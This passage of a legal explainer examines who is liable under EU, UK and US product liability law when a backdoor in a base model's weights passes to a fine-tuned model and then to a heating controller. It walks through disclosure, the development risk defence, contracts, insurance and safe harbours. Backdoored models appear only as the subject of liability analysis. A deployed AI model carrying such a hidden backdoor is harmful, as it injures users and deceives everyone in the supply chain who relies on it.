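If A is exempt, B and C are still liable to D for the flaw in A's weights. Suppose a court awards D €100,000. D can collect the whole sum from either company, and whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. C loses that right if B was a small enterprise when it put its model on the market and C waived the right by contract. In that case B may pay nothing, even though it chose the base model.

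### Proving the defect

D knows only that the water was too hot. If D presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order C to disclose relevant evidence, and C may have to compile a document from records it already holds. D would want the lineage record, audit reports and a log of the controller's commands. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.

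This duty covers only evidence that C has, so if C never asked B for a lineage record, it has none to disclose. Germany goes further than the Directive requires by letting courts order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But a supplier can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the refusal doesn't count against C.

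Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- C fails to disclose the evidence it has to
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include some of the regulatory duties described earlier
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

Scalding water from a controller with a temperature limit is probably an obvious malfunction. The deleted photos are a harder case, because C could argue that D deleted them by mistake.

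The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, D only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. D doesn't have to explain how the model works. C can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

One successful claim may help other owners. For especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, the European Union wants courts to be able to treat one item as defective because another from the same production series was. This idea fits copies of a weights file with the same hash well, but not fine-tuned derivatives, because later training may have removed the flaw.

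### Could anyone have discovered the flaw?

C's best hope is the development risk defence. C escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever C itself knew, so C can't rely on never having read the research on backdoors. It probably can't rely on B's refusal to share the weights either, since the test is whether science made discovery possible, regardless of C's contract.

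It is less clear whether somebody must have been able to discover the flaw in the individual product or only the general risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but it had no test to tell which bags were infected. The court rejected the defence because the producers already knew about the risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar view in 1995 about mineral-water bottles with cracks too fine to detect.

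Hidden flaws in models look very similar to the flaw in the blood case. Before December 2026, researchers had published work showing that models can contain backdoors, acquire traits from unrelated data and habitually write insecure code. These risks were therefore known before any product covered by the new Directive reached the market. If courts follow the blood ruling, the defence will rarely succeed for these three kinds of flaw, and would mainly protect firms from liability for a kind of flaw that nobody had yet described.

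C would argue for a narrower test, met if nobody could have found this particular backdoor. The Directive refers to discovering "the defectiveness", which gives C some support, and the English and German rulings don't bind courts elsewhere in the EU. An expert could test the argument by running every auditing method available at the time on a preserved copy of the weights. If none found the backdoor, C would have good evidence, though somebody might have found it with a different prompt.

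Better tools will gradually weaken this argument too. Three independent methods that each find 40% of such flaws would together find about 78%. The Directive doesn't specify how likely discovery must be for a flaw to count as discoverable, so judges will have to decide.

They will also have to decide which date matters. The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A product stays within C's control for as long as C can supply updates. Suppose C sells the controller in January 2027, researchers publish a scanner that can find the backdoor in June 2028, and the controller scalds D that September. C could argue the word "or" lets it rely on the state of knowledge in January 2027. But the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests C should have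 used the new scanner and sent out a fix.

A firm that can't update its product may therefore have a stronger defence than one that can. This would be a poor reason to build a product that can't be updated, since the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities.

Member states can keep existing rules that limit or remove the defence, and can introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all under the 1985 directive. Another state could remove it for AI that controls heating or medical equipment, for example.

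D also needs a national law that implements the Directive, because a directive doesn't by itself give D rights against a private company. Germany published its Act on 27 October 2026. In Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published the next day, lawyers described progress across the EU as uneven and put Spain at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the 9 December deadline. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't always make up for missing legislation.

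### If D is a business

Now suppose D is a hotel company and the backdoor deletes its bookings. D can't claim under the Directive, because only individuals can, and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A self-employed person who kept work files with family photos couldn't claim for the work files either. A hotel guest scalded in the shower could still claim for the injury if the flaw caused it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that software sold only to businesses is largely outside the Directive.

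In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped the hotel. It would have covered claims by companies as well as people. Liability would still have depended on fault, so the hotel would have had to prove that somebody was careless, but courts could in some cases have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, though the hotel might not have obtained it, since a heating controller is not necessarily high-risk. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

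The hotel therefore depends mainly on its contract with C, which in turn depends on its contract with B. The following clauses matter most for inherited flaws:

| Clause | What it should contain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of lineage | A list of every model and dataset that affected the weights, with hashes, and how far upstream B searched | B promises only "to the best of its knowledge" and never asks A |
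| Audit right | Permission to test the exact version supplied, and to test it again after an upstream warning | B can't give access to training data that only A has |
| Indemnity | A promise by B to cover C's losses, including customers' claims, if an undeclared component causes harm | B can't afford to pay |
| Cap | A higher limit for false statements about lineage than for ordinary faults | The standard cap covers everything |

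A warranty that the model has no hidden flaws would be broader than a warranty of lineage, but B couldn't check whether it was true. A careful supplier would refuse to sign it or charge a lot for the risk. B can verify most of a lineage warranty, so C is more likely to get one, and C can test part of it. A lineage warranty doesn't cover flaws in components that B declared correctly, so C needs the indemnity to cover those as well.

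Who bears the loss often depends on liability caps. Suppose the hotel loses €800,000. C's liability to the hotel is capped at €500,000, B's liability to C is capped at one year's fees (€60,000), and A licenses the weights "as is" with no liability.

| Party | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| A, which published the weights | €0 |
| B, which fine-tuned the model | €60,000 |
| C, which built the controller | €440,000 |
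| D, the hotel | €300,000 |

The parties that knew the most about the model pay the least. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. C could negotiate a higher cap with B, but it can only accept or reject A's licence.

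### The United Kingdom

The UK's strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, a summary of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. D could probably sue C over the controller today, but the Act would not cover B's model on its own. The taskforce thinks judges can extend existing law to deal with AI, including its complex supply chains.

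On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed changing the Act to treat software and AI systems as products, in *Product liability*. It also asks whether AI models should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). If they did, both B and C could be liable, and so could A if it supplied the weights commercially. Software would not be exempt just because it is open source.

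The proposals differ most from EU law when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. If D has an arguable case, C could choose between two courses, as Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes. It could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or it could try to disprove the defect and risk paying in full. With damages of £100,000 and £20,000 of legal costs that C can't recover, C would save money by contesting the claim only if

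(1 − q) × £100,000 + £20,000 < £50,000

where q is C's chance of disproving the defect. C would need a chance above 70%. Given how little a clean audit proves, many firms would probably accept the 50%. D would get some money sooner, but would receive only half the damages even if the controller really was defective.

D would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the Law Commission has not proposed a presumption of causation. The proposals also keep the development risk defence, so the argument over the infected blood would continue. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its recommendations late that year. Northern Ireland has to follow the EU Directive in the meantime.

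### The United States

American product liability comes mainly from state law. An influential summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defines products mainly as tangible goods. C's controller is tangible, so D could bring a strict liability claim over the burn. For a design defect, courts in many states would expect D to point to a safer design that C could reasonably have used. D may not be able to show how anyone could have removed an unknown backdoor, but an independent temperature cut-off would be an obvious alternative.

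Whether B's model counts as a product is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app, but not over ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the case. D could sue B for negligence whether or not the model is a product, but would have to prove that B was careless. In many states, a business can't recover a purely financial loss through either kind of claim and has to rely on its contract.

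The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, and this provision might cover B. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, which would help C if B insisted on a low liability cap. It wouldn't require anyone to record lineage.

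### Insurance

C could be fully liable to D and have no insurance for the claim, because some insurers now exclude AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies and excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another applies to product liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover managers and professional services. C should therefore read its policy before it adds the model to its product.

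Shared base models give insurers reason to be cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use one base model and the claims come from a single flaw in it, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is still ten, but the insurer needs enough capital to pay 1,000 claims in one year. Lineage records would help the insurer limit how many of its customers depend on the same model.

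Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla launched a policy backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. An insurer that examines a model before covering it could encourage better checks.

### Does strict liability lead to better checks?

The best argument for strict liability is that C can find precautions that no regulator would think to require. Suppose an independent cut-off adds €2 to the cost of each controller and prevents a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €50,000 injury. It saves €5 of expected harm per controller, so a firm that pays for injuries should fit it. C doesn't need to know anything about backdoors to calculate this, and the cut-off works against flaws that an audit would miss. The Directive is too new for anyone to have measured whether firms respond this way.

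Liability is a weak incentive for a small firm that couldn't pay a large award. A firm with €100,000 in assets would lose no more from a €10 million claim than from a €100,000 one. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers were willing to cover the risk.

Liability could also deter companies from releasing open weights. A company that publishes a model commercially may earn nothing from most of the people who download it, yet a flaw could lead to claims over thousands of products. The non-commercial exemption protects universities and volunteers, but not a company whose free model supports its paid business. Exempting every free model would remove that deterrent, but it would also excuse A, which has the training data and checkpoints and is often the only party that can repair the flaw. A more reasonable rule would exempt free publishers from damages only if they keep lineage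 records and pass on warnings. A would then have some responsibility without being liable for harm from every product built on its weights.

A more worrying objection is that liability may discourage firms from looking for flaws. An audit report that mentions odd behaviour could become D's best evidence. Under fault-based law, a firm that finds a flaw and sells the model anyway is in a worse position than one that reasonably never looked. The Directive weakens the incentive not to look, because what C actually knew doesn't affect the development risk defence. But C might still hope that D will find it harder to prove a defect without a report. Making audit reports secret would encourage more audits but deprive D of evidence. Courts could instead refuse to treat the decision to run an audit as a sign of fault, while still letting D see the findings.

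It is fair to make C pay D first, even if C can't inspect the model, provided C can recover a reasonable share from suppliers that knew more. C is the easiest company to find and sue, so it may have to pay for a flaw that began in A's weights. But C chose the model and decided what the model could control. Unlike D, it can also buy from a supplier that shares records, restrict the model's permissions and spread the cost of claims across its customers. The Directive leaves C's recovery from suppliers mostly to national law and contracts, where small integrators are weakest.

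### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it follows specified practices. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018, which gives companies a defence to certain claims if their cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Developers would have to publish model cards and specifications and keep them up to date.

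Immunity would be a poor fit for hidden flaws. A firm could complete all the paperwork and still sell a model with a backdoor, and the injured person would then bear the loss. Ordinary model cards also leave out much of the lineage that investigators would need. A narrower safe harbour could presume that a firm had taken reasonable care if it:

- kept a complete lineage record and a copy of the weights it supplied
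- had the model audited with published methods, and kept the findings
- passed on serious warnings within a fixed time
- repeated the relevant tests after each substantial change.

The EU would have to amend the Directive to apply even this to D's claim for the burn, because the Directive bars member states from offering less protection than it sets out. Member states could still use a safe harbour in negligence claims by businesses, or when B and C divide the cost of compensating D. For example, if B had kept full records and C had ignored B's warning, C would pay more of the €100,000.

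The protection should end as soon as a firm learns of a flaw and fails to act. The firm also has to keep the weights so that a court can check that the audit was genuine. An expert could rerun the reported tests and see whether the results match.
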